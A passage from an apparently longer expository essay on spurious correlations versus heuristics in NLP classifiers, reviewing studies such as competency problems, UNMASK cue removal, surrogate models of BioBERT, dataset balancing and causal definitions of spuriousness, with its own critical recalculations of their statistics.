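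A better test is to change the premise and see whether the model's answer changes, because a model that ignores the premise would give the same answer both times. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected examples that simple classifiers could get right and so were likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote the premises by hand to make a different label correct, and left the hypotheses unchanged. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise has her walking the ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails it.

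Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT with improved training, on the ordinary data, artifacts included, and then tested it on the edited examples. For five of the six possible label changes in the SNLI examples, RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% right. It got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A word-counting classifier that saw both sentences got 16% right overall. They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", because they show that a model might be ignoring the premise but don't prove that it is.

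I would describe RoBERTa's result less favourably than the paper's title does. The model averages 73% over the six changes, compared with 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set.

Some of the drop may come from the unusual wording of the edited sentences, but the 42% suggests that a neutral-looking hypothesis still makes the model more likely to predict "neutral". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, a 2023 follow-up, covered more tasks and datasets. It found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

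### Imitating a model with a simpler one

These tests show whether a model uses the premise, but not which cues it relies on. Elangovan and colleagues tried to identify the cues by building a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. They argue that if a few surface patterns can reproduce the complicated model's answers, there is no evidence that the complicated model has learned anything more.

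The model they wanted to explain comes from an earlier project. In *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction…*, Elangovan, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, to find statements that one protein chemically modifies another. They took the labels from a database that lists such relations and the papers that report them. A pair of proteins mentioned in an abstract was a positive example if the database listed a relation between them for that paper, and a negative example otherwise. Labelling this way takes little effort, but some labels are wrong because the database can omit a relation that the abstract describes.

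The surrogate study covers one type of relation, phosphorylation, and proceeds in four steps.

1. The researchers looked through BioBERT's predictions and wrote down surface patterns that might explain them. The patterns were how much of the text the two protein names take up, how many words it takes to span both names and a trigger word such as "interacts", the same span for any trigger word, and what share of the sentences contain both names.
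2. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on common words. They then passed its prediction and the hand-made patterns to a decision tree, which asks at most four yes-or-no questions before it answers.
3. They fitted this surrogate once to the true labels and once to BioBERT's predictions, and measured the agreement in each case with Cohen's kappa.
4. They repeated the comparison on BioBERT's more confident predictions for a random selection of new abstracts.

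In the invented sentence "A phosphorylates B, and B binds C", the shortest span containing "phosphorylates" and both members of the pair is three words for A and B, but seven for A and C. A rule that accepts short spans would pick the right pair without using any grammar.

Elangovan and colleagues did the same for ChemProt, a dataset of relations between proteins and chemicals, and for SNLI, where they used patterns such as hypothesis length and negation. The table gives the kappas for the full surrogate.

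| What the surrogate imitates | Phosphorylation | ChemProt | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, test set | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Model's predictions, test set | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Model's confident predictions, new abstracts | 0.85 | 0.44 | not tested |

For phosphorylation, the surrogate's predictions match BioBERT's more closely than they match the correct labels, and they match BioBERT's even more closely on new abstracts. Experts checked 30 of BioBERT's confident phosphorylation predictions on new abstracts and found only six correct. BioBERT's precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) was therefore 20%, compared with 62.5% on the test set. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that reliance on surface patterns may explain the drop.

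The kappas are weaker evidence for this than they look, though it may well be true. The true labels contain errors from the database, which no rule based on the text can reproduce. BioBERT's predictions depend only on the text, so a simple rule could match them more closely even if BioBERT read well. The researchers also chose the patterns by looking at BioBERT's predictions, and they appear to have fitted and scored each surrogate on the same examples. Both would raise the surrogates' agreement with BioBERT.

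BioBERT also made few positive predictions. The test set has 352 protein pairs, of which 44 are positive, but BioBERT labelled only 24 as positive. A precision of 62.5% means that 15 of those were right, so it missed 29 of the 44 relations. It agreed with the true labels on 314 pairs, or 89%, but chance agreement is already 82% when positives are this rare. Its kappa with the truth is therefore

$$\frac{0.892-0.824}{1-0.824}\approx0.39.$$

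So there is little success here to explain. If the 24 pairs were mostly the plainest cases, they would be easy to imitate regardless of how BioBERT worked, because a plain statement such as "A phosphorylates B" also has a short span.

Agreement with BioBERT rose to 0.85 on new abstracts, but it also rose for the naive Bayes classifier, which uses only words. That classifier's kappa with BioBERT's predictions was 0.25 on the test set and 0.77 on the new abstracts, so most of the agreement on new abstracts is possible without the distance patterns. The new sample also contains only predictions from the most confident quarter, which leaves out the borderline cases and could by itself make BioBERT easier to imitate.

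The fall in precision could also happen without any change in how the model works. On the test set, BioBERT found 15 of 44 real relations and wrongly flagged 9 of 308 other pairs. Suppose that in ordinary abstracts only 20 pairs in 1,000 are real phosphorylation relations. At the same rates, BioBERT would find about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 29 other pairs, for a precision of 19%. The rarity of real relations could therefore produce a drop of this size. This calculation doesn't rule out surface patterns as a cause, because nobody knows the true share of real relations and confident predictions should be more accurate than average.

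Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that correlation need not imply causation, and that the further tests needed to establish the cause are difficult to design. In most sentences, span and meaning lead to the same answer, so a model that uses either will agree with a surrogate that uses the other. To tell which one BioBERT uses, one would have to lengthen the span without changing the relation and check whether its answer changes.

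A surrogate that fails to imitate a model is even less informative. On ChemProt, the hand-made patterns added almost nothing to the words, and on SNLI the agreement never exceeded 0.34. The SNLI model may still rely on spurious cues. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored 67% from the hypotheses alone, a kappa of about 0.5, so SNLI contains stronger cues than this surrogate could detect. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a large model may learn thousands of rare patterns, while a small surrogate can detect only a few dominant ones that people have already thought of.

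### Removing a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) address both limitations in *UNMASK*. Their system proposes cues automatically, then removes each one from real examples to see whether the model's answer changes. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI.

GPT-4o searched for candidate cues in 5,000 training examples, which it received in small batches without labels. For each pattern it found, it wrote a description and a one-line program that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One such program checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the programs. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 candidates remained.

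The system next checks whether the cue is in the data. It runs each program on all 5,000 examples and keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation. It measures the strength of each association by an odds ratio. The ratio for negation in the hypothesis is 2.86, so the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high with a negation as without. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

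Two further stages test whether the model uses the cue. The first checks whether the model gives the wrong label unusually often on examples where the cue points to it. All ten patterns passed. In the second, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the intended answer. The system counts a cue as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

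By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of them.

| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Edited examples | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | yes | yes |
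| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | no | no |

The cue in the last row has the strongest association with its label, yet neither model passed the test for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as proof that a model need not use a strong cue in the data. The principle is right, but this result is weak evidence for it. Removing the cue lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, about as much as for negation, which passed the test. But the negation result rests on 421 examples and this one on 27. They estimate that a test that small had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The fourth row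 and two similar cues are better evidence. For these, the same edits clearly lowered BERT's probability but hardly changed RoBERTa's.

The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. When an example contains several cues, the system removes them together (four in one case), so each figure is an upper bound on what the individual cue contributes. The edits can also change the meaning slightly. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 strictly preserved the label and five were borderline, for instance where "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten did turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, a model that understood every sentence would lower the probability it assigns to contradiction by up to ten points on average. That could account for some of the smaller effects, but not for the differences between BERT and RoBERTa.

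Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained the models to rely less on the cues, and tested them on HANS, where the word-overlap rule often fails and guessing gets 50%. The best method raised BERT from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa from 74.5% to 78.6%. These scores are averages over three training runs that differ only in their random starting points, and the runs varied a lot. On the part of HANS that most directly tests word overlap, a closely related method gave BERT scores of 37%, 51% and 75%. The results for which cues each model uses were the same in all three runs, but every run used the same list of cues and the same edits. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with a different language model in place of GPT-4o, eight of the ten final cues resembled the originals.

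The system cannot find cues that no short program can detect, such as a topic or a style of writing. It can also miss a heuristic. On two sets of film reviews, it found that words like "superb" and "terrible" strongly predict the label, but removing them hardly changed BERT's answers, so it reported that BERT used none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct because such words express the opinion that the task is about. But each edit has to keep a positive review positive and a negative one negative, so other favourable or unfavourable words usually remain. A model that merely counted such words could therefore also give mostly the same answers after the edits.

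The opposite problem appears in their results for CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Removing religious words such as "Muslim" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. The system lists both kinds of word as spurious, although only the insults are a sensible reason to call a comment toxic.

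## When a word predicts the label, is the correlation spurious?

Ravuru and Srivastava's system treats "Muslim" and "idiot" alike because they define a cue as spurious if a label is more or less common among texts with the cue than among texts in general. Every useful cue meets this condition. They tell the language model that proposes candidate cues to look for patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task", but their definition has no exception for words that predict the label for a good reason.

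*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes an equally strict position, arguing that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious in any task that requires understanding language. If this is right, heuristics are not a separate category from spurious correlations, because the word "good" is as spurious a sign of praise as an email signature.

### Competency problems

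Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. If $x_i$ stands for the presence of a feature and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels, this means that

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\quad\text{for every label } y \text{ and every feature } x_i.$$

For a word not to predict the label in two-label sentiment analysis, half of the reviews that contain it, even a word like "amazing", would have to be negative. In NLI, the sentence pairs that contain "sleeping" would have to be split equally among the three labels. Most of the analysis uses words as features.

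According to this argument, a competent speaker would not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, because the word can occur in a negated sentence, a sarcastic one or a metaphor, and the review's meaning depends on how its words combine. If "amazing" still predicts praise in a collection of reviews, the correlation reflects how often people write certain things about films, and a model that learns it has learned something "extra-linguistic".

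Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately should exploit the link between "amazing" and praise. They object to exploiting it when the goal is a machine that understands how people express opinions. Their position concerns whether a model has a linguistic skill, so they can accept that a word list is accurate on typical reviews.

The position is easier to accept for NLI than for sentiment analysis. In NLI there is no obvious reason for "sleeping" to favour any label, whereas "amazing" has a positive meaning. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) built on this work in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, but limited themselves to NLI and duplicate-question detection, where they considered the assumption relatively uncontroversial.

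Gardner and colleagues also make an exception. They examined sentences in which a phrase could belong to either a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" describes the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. The features were pairs of a verb and a preposition. The pair "have" and "of" strongly predicts that the phrase belongs to the noun, but they do not count this as an artifact, because English grammar hardly allows anything else. The exception is sensible, but it rests on knowledge of English rather than on the strength of the correlation.

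### How writers' habits produce a correlation

Even if a task is a competency problem in principle, people who write examples for it will probably introduce correlations. Gardner and colleagues model this as a process of rejection, in which a writer thinks of an example from an ideal, balanced distribution. If the example pairs a certain word with a label that seems wrong for it, the writer discards the example with probability $r$ and thinks of another.

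Suppose that writers think of 1,000 reviews containing "amazing", 500 positive and 500 negative, and that $r=0.2$. They keep all the positive ones and about 400 of the negative ones. The positive share is then $500/900$, or 0.556. In general, the positive examples keep their original weight of $\tfrac12$ and the negative ones shrink to $\tfrac12(1-r)$, so

$$p=\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

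Writers' replacement examples go through the same process, so they don't change the ratio. The share is one half when $r=0$ and approaches 1 as $r$ approaches 1.

Collecting more reviews from the same writers does not help. If $n$ reviews contain the word, the observed share varies around $p$ with the ordinary binomial variance,

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}.$$

(The paper prints the fraction with an extra square, apparently by mistake.) For $r=0.2$, the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.05 with 100 reviews and 0.005 with 10,000. Having more reviews makes the estimate of 0.556 more precise but does not move the share towards 0.5.

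Recruiting more writers helps only to the extent that their habits differ. One person's fondness for a word can cancel out another's dislike of it, but shared instructions, or the way most people use "amazing", will affect the whole group in the same way.

Gardner and colleagues intend the model to reproduce the result of people's writing habits, without claiming that people actually write the way it describes. It does reproduce that result for a simple kind of bias. It also assumes a balanced distribution for the writers to depart from. One can imagine such a distribution for NLI, but it is less clear that people who mostly use "amazing" to praise things are distorting anything.

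### Testing for artifacts in SNLI

The rejection model leads to a statistical test. If writers have no bias regarding a word, the share of its examples with a given label, $\hat p$, should differ from the ideal share $p_0$ only by chance. The test measures the difference in standard errors:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

SNLI has three labels, so $p_0=\tfrac13$. Gardner and colleagues tested each of the roughly 28,000 words in its vocabulary. At their 1% significance level, about 280 words would fail by chance even if none were biased. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. This lowers the level to $0.01/28{,}000$, or about 0.00000036, so a word needs a $z$ of at least about 4.96 to count as an artifact.

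The table uses an invented word that appears with the label "neutral" 38.3% of the time, five percentage points more than the ideal. For different numbers of occurrences, it gives the word's $z$ and the lowest share that the test would flag.

| Occurrences of the word | $z$ if the share is 38.3% | Artifact? | Lowest share that counts as an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | no | 56.7% |
| 900 | 3.2 | no | 41.1% |
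| 3,600 | 6.4 | yes | 37.2% |
| 100,000 | 33.5 | yes | 34.1% |

The word counts as an artifact once it has occurred about 2,190 times, although its relation to the label is the same throughout. Gardner and colleagues observed the same effect in SNLI itself. Far fewer words passed the threshold in a random sample of about a quarter of the training set, even though the same people had written those examples with the same habits. Their biases are just as strong in the smaller sample, but it provides weaker evidence of them.

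*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) explains that in any significance test, even a tiny effect can be significant in a large enough sample, and a large effect may not be in a small one. The test can therefore miss a rare word that predicts the label perfectly. For example, a word that occurs ten times in SNLI, always in contradictions, has a $z$ of only 4.5, which is too low for the test to flag it.

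The test finds the familiar cues. In SNLI's training set, Serrano and colleagues found "nobody" in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples, which gives a $z$ of about 68. But the test also flags many words with much weaker correlations, such as "for" and "to", which have the highest $z$ for "neutral". Earlier searches ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, so they missed frequent words that predict one only weakly.

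Gardner and colleagues then checked whether such words influence models. They tested ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label they chose the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model one word at a time, as either the premise or the hypothesis, and left the other empty. On average, the model gave a label a higher probability for its high-$z$ words than for its low-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, an NLI dataset with about a hundredth as much data, the difference for entailment in a RoBERTa model was only 2.2 points.

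The models have evidently learned something about these words, but they may not rely on it when they process whole sentences. If the only input is "nobody", the model has no relation between sentences to judge, so even one that normally compares premise and hypothesis could predict the most common label. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that these unnatural inputs may not reflect how the models treat the words in context.

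*ToMATO* (2025) introduces a benchmark for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, and uses the test to compare it with three other benchmarks. It counts the words that are unusually common or uncommon in correct answer options, with a much lower threshold of 1.96. This flags 1.16% of the vocabulary in the new benchmark and between 3.34% and 6.04% in the others, and the paper concludes that the new benchmark has the fewest spurious correlations between words and answers. But a threshold of 1.96 in either direction flags about 5% of common words by chance, so none of these percentages is clearly higher than would be expected by chance. The number of flagged words also depends on how often each word occurs, so a benchmark can look cleaner simply because it is smaller.

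### Correlation without influence, and influence without correlation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that Gardner and colleagues group together quite different kinds of correlation. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. But we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, and not ones who use "amazing" to mean "bad". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also doesn't change the opinion, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does.

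To make the difference precise, Eisenstein uses a toy grammar that generates short restaurant reviews. Each review has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb that may be negated ("is" or "isn't") and a favourable or unfavourable adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The grammar first chooses a subject and an opinion together, with these probabilities:

- pizza and positive, or sushi and negative: $(1+\alpha)/4$ each
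- pizza and negative, or sushi and positive: $(1-\alpha)/4$ each

If $\alpha$ is above zero, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar then generates words to express the opinion. A positive review contains "is delicious" with probability $\beta_+$ and "isn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative review contains "is disappointing" with probability $\beta_-$ and "isn't delicious" otherwise.

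Suppose that $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta_+=0.9$ and $\beta_-=0.7$. Three quarters of pizza reviews are then positive. Out of every 100 positive reviews, 90 contain "delicious" and 10 contain "isn't". Out of every 100 negative reviews, 30 contain both words and the other 70 contain neither. So 90 of the 120 reviews with "delicious" are positive, and 30 of the 40 with "isn't" are negative, which is 75% in both cases. The last column of the table uses a different criterion, which is whether changing only that word would change the opinion.

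| Cue | Share with its usual label | Share if $\alpha=0$ and $\beta_+=\beta_-=\tfrac12$ | Does changing the word change the opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 75% positive | 50% | no |
| "delicious" | 75% positive | 50% | yes |
| "isn't" | 75% negative | 50% | yes |

"Pizza" predicts the opinion as well as "delicious" does, but doesn't influence it. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to such a word, because changing only that word doesn't change the label. In the balanced setting, no word predicts the label, yet changing "delicious" to "disappointing" still always reverses the opinion. Correlation and influence can therefore each occur without the other.

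Eisenstein also shows that few datasets could satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition. All the words in this tiny grammar are uninformative only if reviewers like pizza and sushi equally and negate exactly half of their sentences, whatever their opinion. A larger grammar would add more requirements like these. Reviewers who negate fewer than half of their sentences are not biased in any reasonable sense, so Gardner and colleagues are wrong to attribute these correlations only to bias and the way instructions influence writers.

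The causal criterion gives a practical reason to worry more about "pizza" than about "delicious". How often people write certain things varies a great deal between kinds of text, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. A model that has learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of a favourable review could fail on reviews from a city where the sushi is better than the pizza. A model that has learned that "delicious" is favourable would fail in the same way only if people started using the word differently. Elangovan and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction between signatures and words like "good".

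But the causal criterion does not always match researchers' judgements of which cues are spurious. In the toy grammar, it treats "isn't" and "delicious" alike, even though only "delicious" expresses an opinion by itself. In NLI, adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis normally turns the pair into a contradiction, so the label is not invariant to negation, yet negation in the hypothesis is one of the best-known artifacts. Eisenstein says that singling it out requires further justification, and suggests that each word should perhaps directly inform only a few of the many tasks a model might learn.

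The causal criterion also concerns the relation between a word and a label, not how a model uses the word. "Good" influences the opinion in a review, but a model that relies only on "good" still gets "not a good film" wrong. So the criterion can distinguish a heuristic from a spurious correlation but not from understanding.

Applying it requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the subject of a restaurant review doesn't determine the opinion, or that a film review's verdict is separate from which actors it names. Eisenstein doubts that anyone can write a complete causal model of language, and recommends using partial knowledge of this kind. Researchers can avoid the difficulty by planting the cue themselves. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) defines spurious features causally, as patterns that correlate with correct answers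 in the training data but do not make them correct. In one of its settings, 90% of the correct solutions to arithmetic problems contain an inserted feature that the rejected solutions never contain. The researchers know this feature is irrelevant because they inserted it, but they can't be equally sure about a word in SNLI.

### Balancing words but not pairs of words

If every correlation between a word and a label is spurious, the obvious remedy is to balance the data until none is left. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this removes either too little or too much. They first separate three meanings that researchers give to "spurious correlation":

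- *ingenuine*: the feature and the label go together for no good reason, as "cat" and "contradiction" do in SNLI
- *ungeneralizable*: the correlation does not hold in new contexts
- *every-word*: any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, as Gardner and colleagues propose

The "ingenuine" sense is closest to how Elangovan and colleagues use the term. Schwartz and Stanovsky regard this sense as somewhat subjective, pointing out that "not" might be a genuine sign of contradiction. The "ungeneralizable" sense doesn't require deciding whether a cue is genuine, but it does require deciding how badly the cue must fail before it counts as spurious. Only the "every-word" sense requires no such judgement, and Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument extends this sense.

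Their example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition exactly. A model trained on it could learn what the words mean and how "not" works, but it could still take a shortcut and memorise the label of each phrase. Given "not very good", it would then answer "positive" because it had memorised "very good", and given "good" alone, it would have to guess.

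One could go on to balance pairs of words. But then "very good" would have to occur equally often with both labels, and so would the other three phrases, and the data would no longer contain any information about the right answers. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the same point with the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| First input | Second input | Label |
|---|---|---|
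| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither input alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. If each pair of inputs also had to occur equally often with both labels, no model could learn the function. In natural language, balancing the labels for every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would likewise remove all information about the label.

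Gardner and colleagues ask for less than that. Their condition covers only simple features, and they concede that what counts as simple is "somewhat arbitrary". The XOR example therefore doesn't refute them, but it shows that somebody has to decide where balancing should stop. "Jaw-dropping" is two words, and there is no principled reason to balance "amazing" but not "jaw-dropping". Word pairs can also be strong cues in practice. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks pairs of neighbouring words by how strongly and how often they go with a label, and each of the top 15 pairs for contradiction has that label more than 85% of the time.

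Serrano and colleagues tried balancing real data by giving each example a weight, without adding or removing any. They chose the weights so that thousands of words would each appear about equally often with each label. The table shows how far the label shares were from balance, on average, before and after weighting. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions are duplicates. The figures for pairs come from 200 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words in each dataset.

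| Dataset | Single words: before → after (points) | Pairs of words: before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 → 4.0 | 5.9 → 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 → 1.2 | 13.4 → 17.3 |
| QQP | 15.4 → 4.7 | 21.5 → 22.4 |

On SNLI, the method made single words more balanced but doubled the average imbalance of word pairs. On MNLI, it failed even for single words, whose imbalance rose from 2.2 to 8.4 points.

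Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples where a word had its usual label and on those where the word had an unusual one. If the words did not influence the model, its errors should be spread evenly between the two groups. On SNLI and QQP, the errors were still concentrated on the unusual examples, far more than chance would explain, though the evidence was weaker than before reweighting. On QNLI, the difference was no longer significant. The test can't show that the words cause the remaining gap, because unusual examples may be harder or of lower quality. Serrano and colleagues mention "favorite", which nearly always goes with "neutral" in SNLI because a photograph seldom shows what somebody's favourite thing is, so an example that pairs the word with another label may be strange in other ways.

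Rewriting examples by hand can also leave an imbalance between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong simplifying assumptions, edits produce balanced data only if they change the label about half the time. People who edited questions about a paragraph came fairly close, with a median of 43% across words, and almost all words in the edited questions were within the range expected by chance. People who edited film reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews contained about as many biased words as the originals. If 55.6% of the reviews containing "popcorn" are positive, and editors reverse every opinion without touching that word, then 55.6% of the edited reviews containing it will be negative. Combining the originals with the edited versions would balance "popcorn", but not the words that the editors swapped to reverse the opinion.

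Some dataset builders remove examples instead. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) uses the $z$-test to reject examples that add to the correlation between a label and a "task-independent" feature. Someone must first decide which features are independent of the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe a related practice as an arms race, in which builders filter out the examples that current models solve easily and larger models soon solve the rest. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built in this way, rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that the larger models find subtler correlations, but accuracy would also have risen if the models had become better at the task.

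### Default meanings

Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether all these correlations should be removed. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, so readers have to fill in the most likely context. A competent reader asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was would have said Joe Biden. The same reader would have said Donald Trump if the question were about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it were about the first season of *The West Wing*. Readers also assume that people are usually happy to receive a gift and that elephants are usually taller than zebras. All these assumptions have exceptions, but a reader without them would understand less.

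By this argument, the link between "good" and praise is part of understanding. Praise is the word's default meaning, which a reader should use unless something in the text overrides it. Gardner and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a model which learns the link has learned something other than language.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a reader can know a default without relying on it blindly. A competent reader takes "good" as praise but changes the interpretation on seeing "not" or recognising sarcasm. The "good" spotter from the kettle example applies the same default but cannot override it. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend learning such correlations, but they also say that a model relying exclusively on them, ignoring the rest of the sentence, is bound to make mistakes.

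It also matters whether the data is for training or testing. Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned with training sets, where a model could learn its defaults. Gardner and colleagues want balanced data for testing competence, and only "presumably" for training. A test with equal numbers of "good" and "not good" prevents a model from scoring well just by knowing that "good" is favourable, but the model can still learn that elsewhere.

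Some texts, however, don't contain enough context to choose between a default and its exceptions. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods of explaining its answer all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that models should be able to decline to answer or ask for more information when the context is insufficient. If a model must always choose a label, guessing from a word in such cases doesn't hurt its accuracy. They offer this one sentence as an illustration, not as evidence of how common the problem is.

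They make an exception for social stereotypes. A correlation between a profession and a gender may be just as real in the data as one between gifts and happiness, but they don't want models to rely on it, because doing so can cause harm. The exception depends on the consequences of using a cue, not on how well the cue predicts the label or whether it has a basis in language.

### What statistics can settle

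In the kettle firm's collection, "good" and the Northgate line occur in the same messages, so any statistic that depends only on the labels and on where a cue occurs, including $z$ and the odds ratio, is the same for both. More messages from the same shop would raise both values of $z$ equally. Yet by Elangovan and colleagues' definitions, "good" is a heuristic and the Northgate line is a spurious correlation.

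*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) separates concepts that we can define from the joint distribution of the observed variables, such as correlation and the odds ratio, from causal concepts, which we can't. It classes "spurious correlation" as causal. Calling a correlation spurious therefore requires a causal assumption, which observational data can't test, however many examples there are. An experiment can test it, so deleting or replacing a cue provides information that counting it does not.

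Messages from other shops would help distinguish the kettle cues, because "good" would still go with praise but the Northgate line would be absent. However, a correlation can be stable across samples even when neither variable causes the other. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so each reliably predicts the other, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense but still useful for prediction. A writing habit that everyone shares can produce a similarly stable correlation.

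Few researchers use the causal sense. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded the reason or reasons given in each for considering a correlation undesirable.

| Why the correlation is undesirable | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
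| A human would not use it | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

A cue can count as spurious for one of these reasons but not for another. "Good" is relevant to a review and humans use it, but it may not generalise to a forum where sarcasm is common. A religious word may predict toxicity labels in new comments from the same site and still be harmful to use. Relevance also has competing definitions. One paper that Bell and Wang quote calls a feature undesirable if it is irrelevant to the label and "neither necessary nor sufficient" for predicting it. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what developers or users intend, and is rarely a property of the data.

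That conclusion is right about the choice of criterion, but many of the questions that follow have factual answers. Anyone with a random sample of the intended texts can estimate how often a heuristic works. If 900 out of 1,000 reviews containing "good" are favourable, the rule is right about 90% of the time when it applies, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. A heuristic also has to be plausible, which depends on why the word and the label should go together. For "good", the reason is the word's meaning. The reason is less obvious for "not" as a sign of contradiction in NLI. Negation is a normal way to contradict somebody, but "The children are not asleep" follows from "The children are playing football in the park". Two researchers could agree on every count in MNLI and still disagree about whether a model that relies on "not" has learned a heuristic or a spurious correlation.

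## Sorting cues by what happens when they are changed

Researchers who disagree about the cue "not" can learn more by editing sentences than by counting them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose two kinds of edit. The first changes the cue in a text that has the label, to see whether the label changes too. The second adds the cue to a text that has neither the cue nor the label, to see whether the label appears.

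One of their examples is the name "Spielberg". Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had pointed out that it can predict favourable reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films get them, although the name expresses no opinion. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays favourable if the name is changed. The other example is an NLI pair in which the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". If "not" is blanked out, the hypothesis reads "The differential will ___ grow", and nobody can work out the label. Researchers have called both cues spurious, but a model should ignore the name and has to take account of "not".

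### Necessity and sufficiency

Let $x_i$ be the cue, $x_{-i}$ the rest of the text and $y$ the label. $Y(X_i=x)$ stands for the label that the text would have if someone set the cue to $x$ and left the rest alone. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with both the cue and the label would lose the label if something else took the cue's place:

$$\text{PN}=p\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y\;\big|\;X_i=x_i,\;X_{-i}=x_{-i},\;Y=y\big)$$

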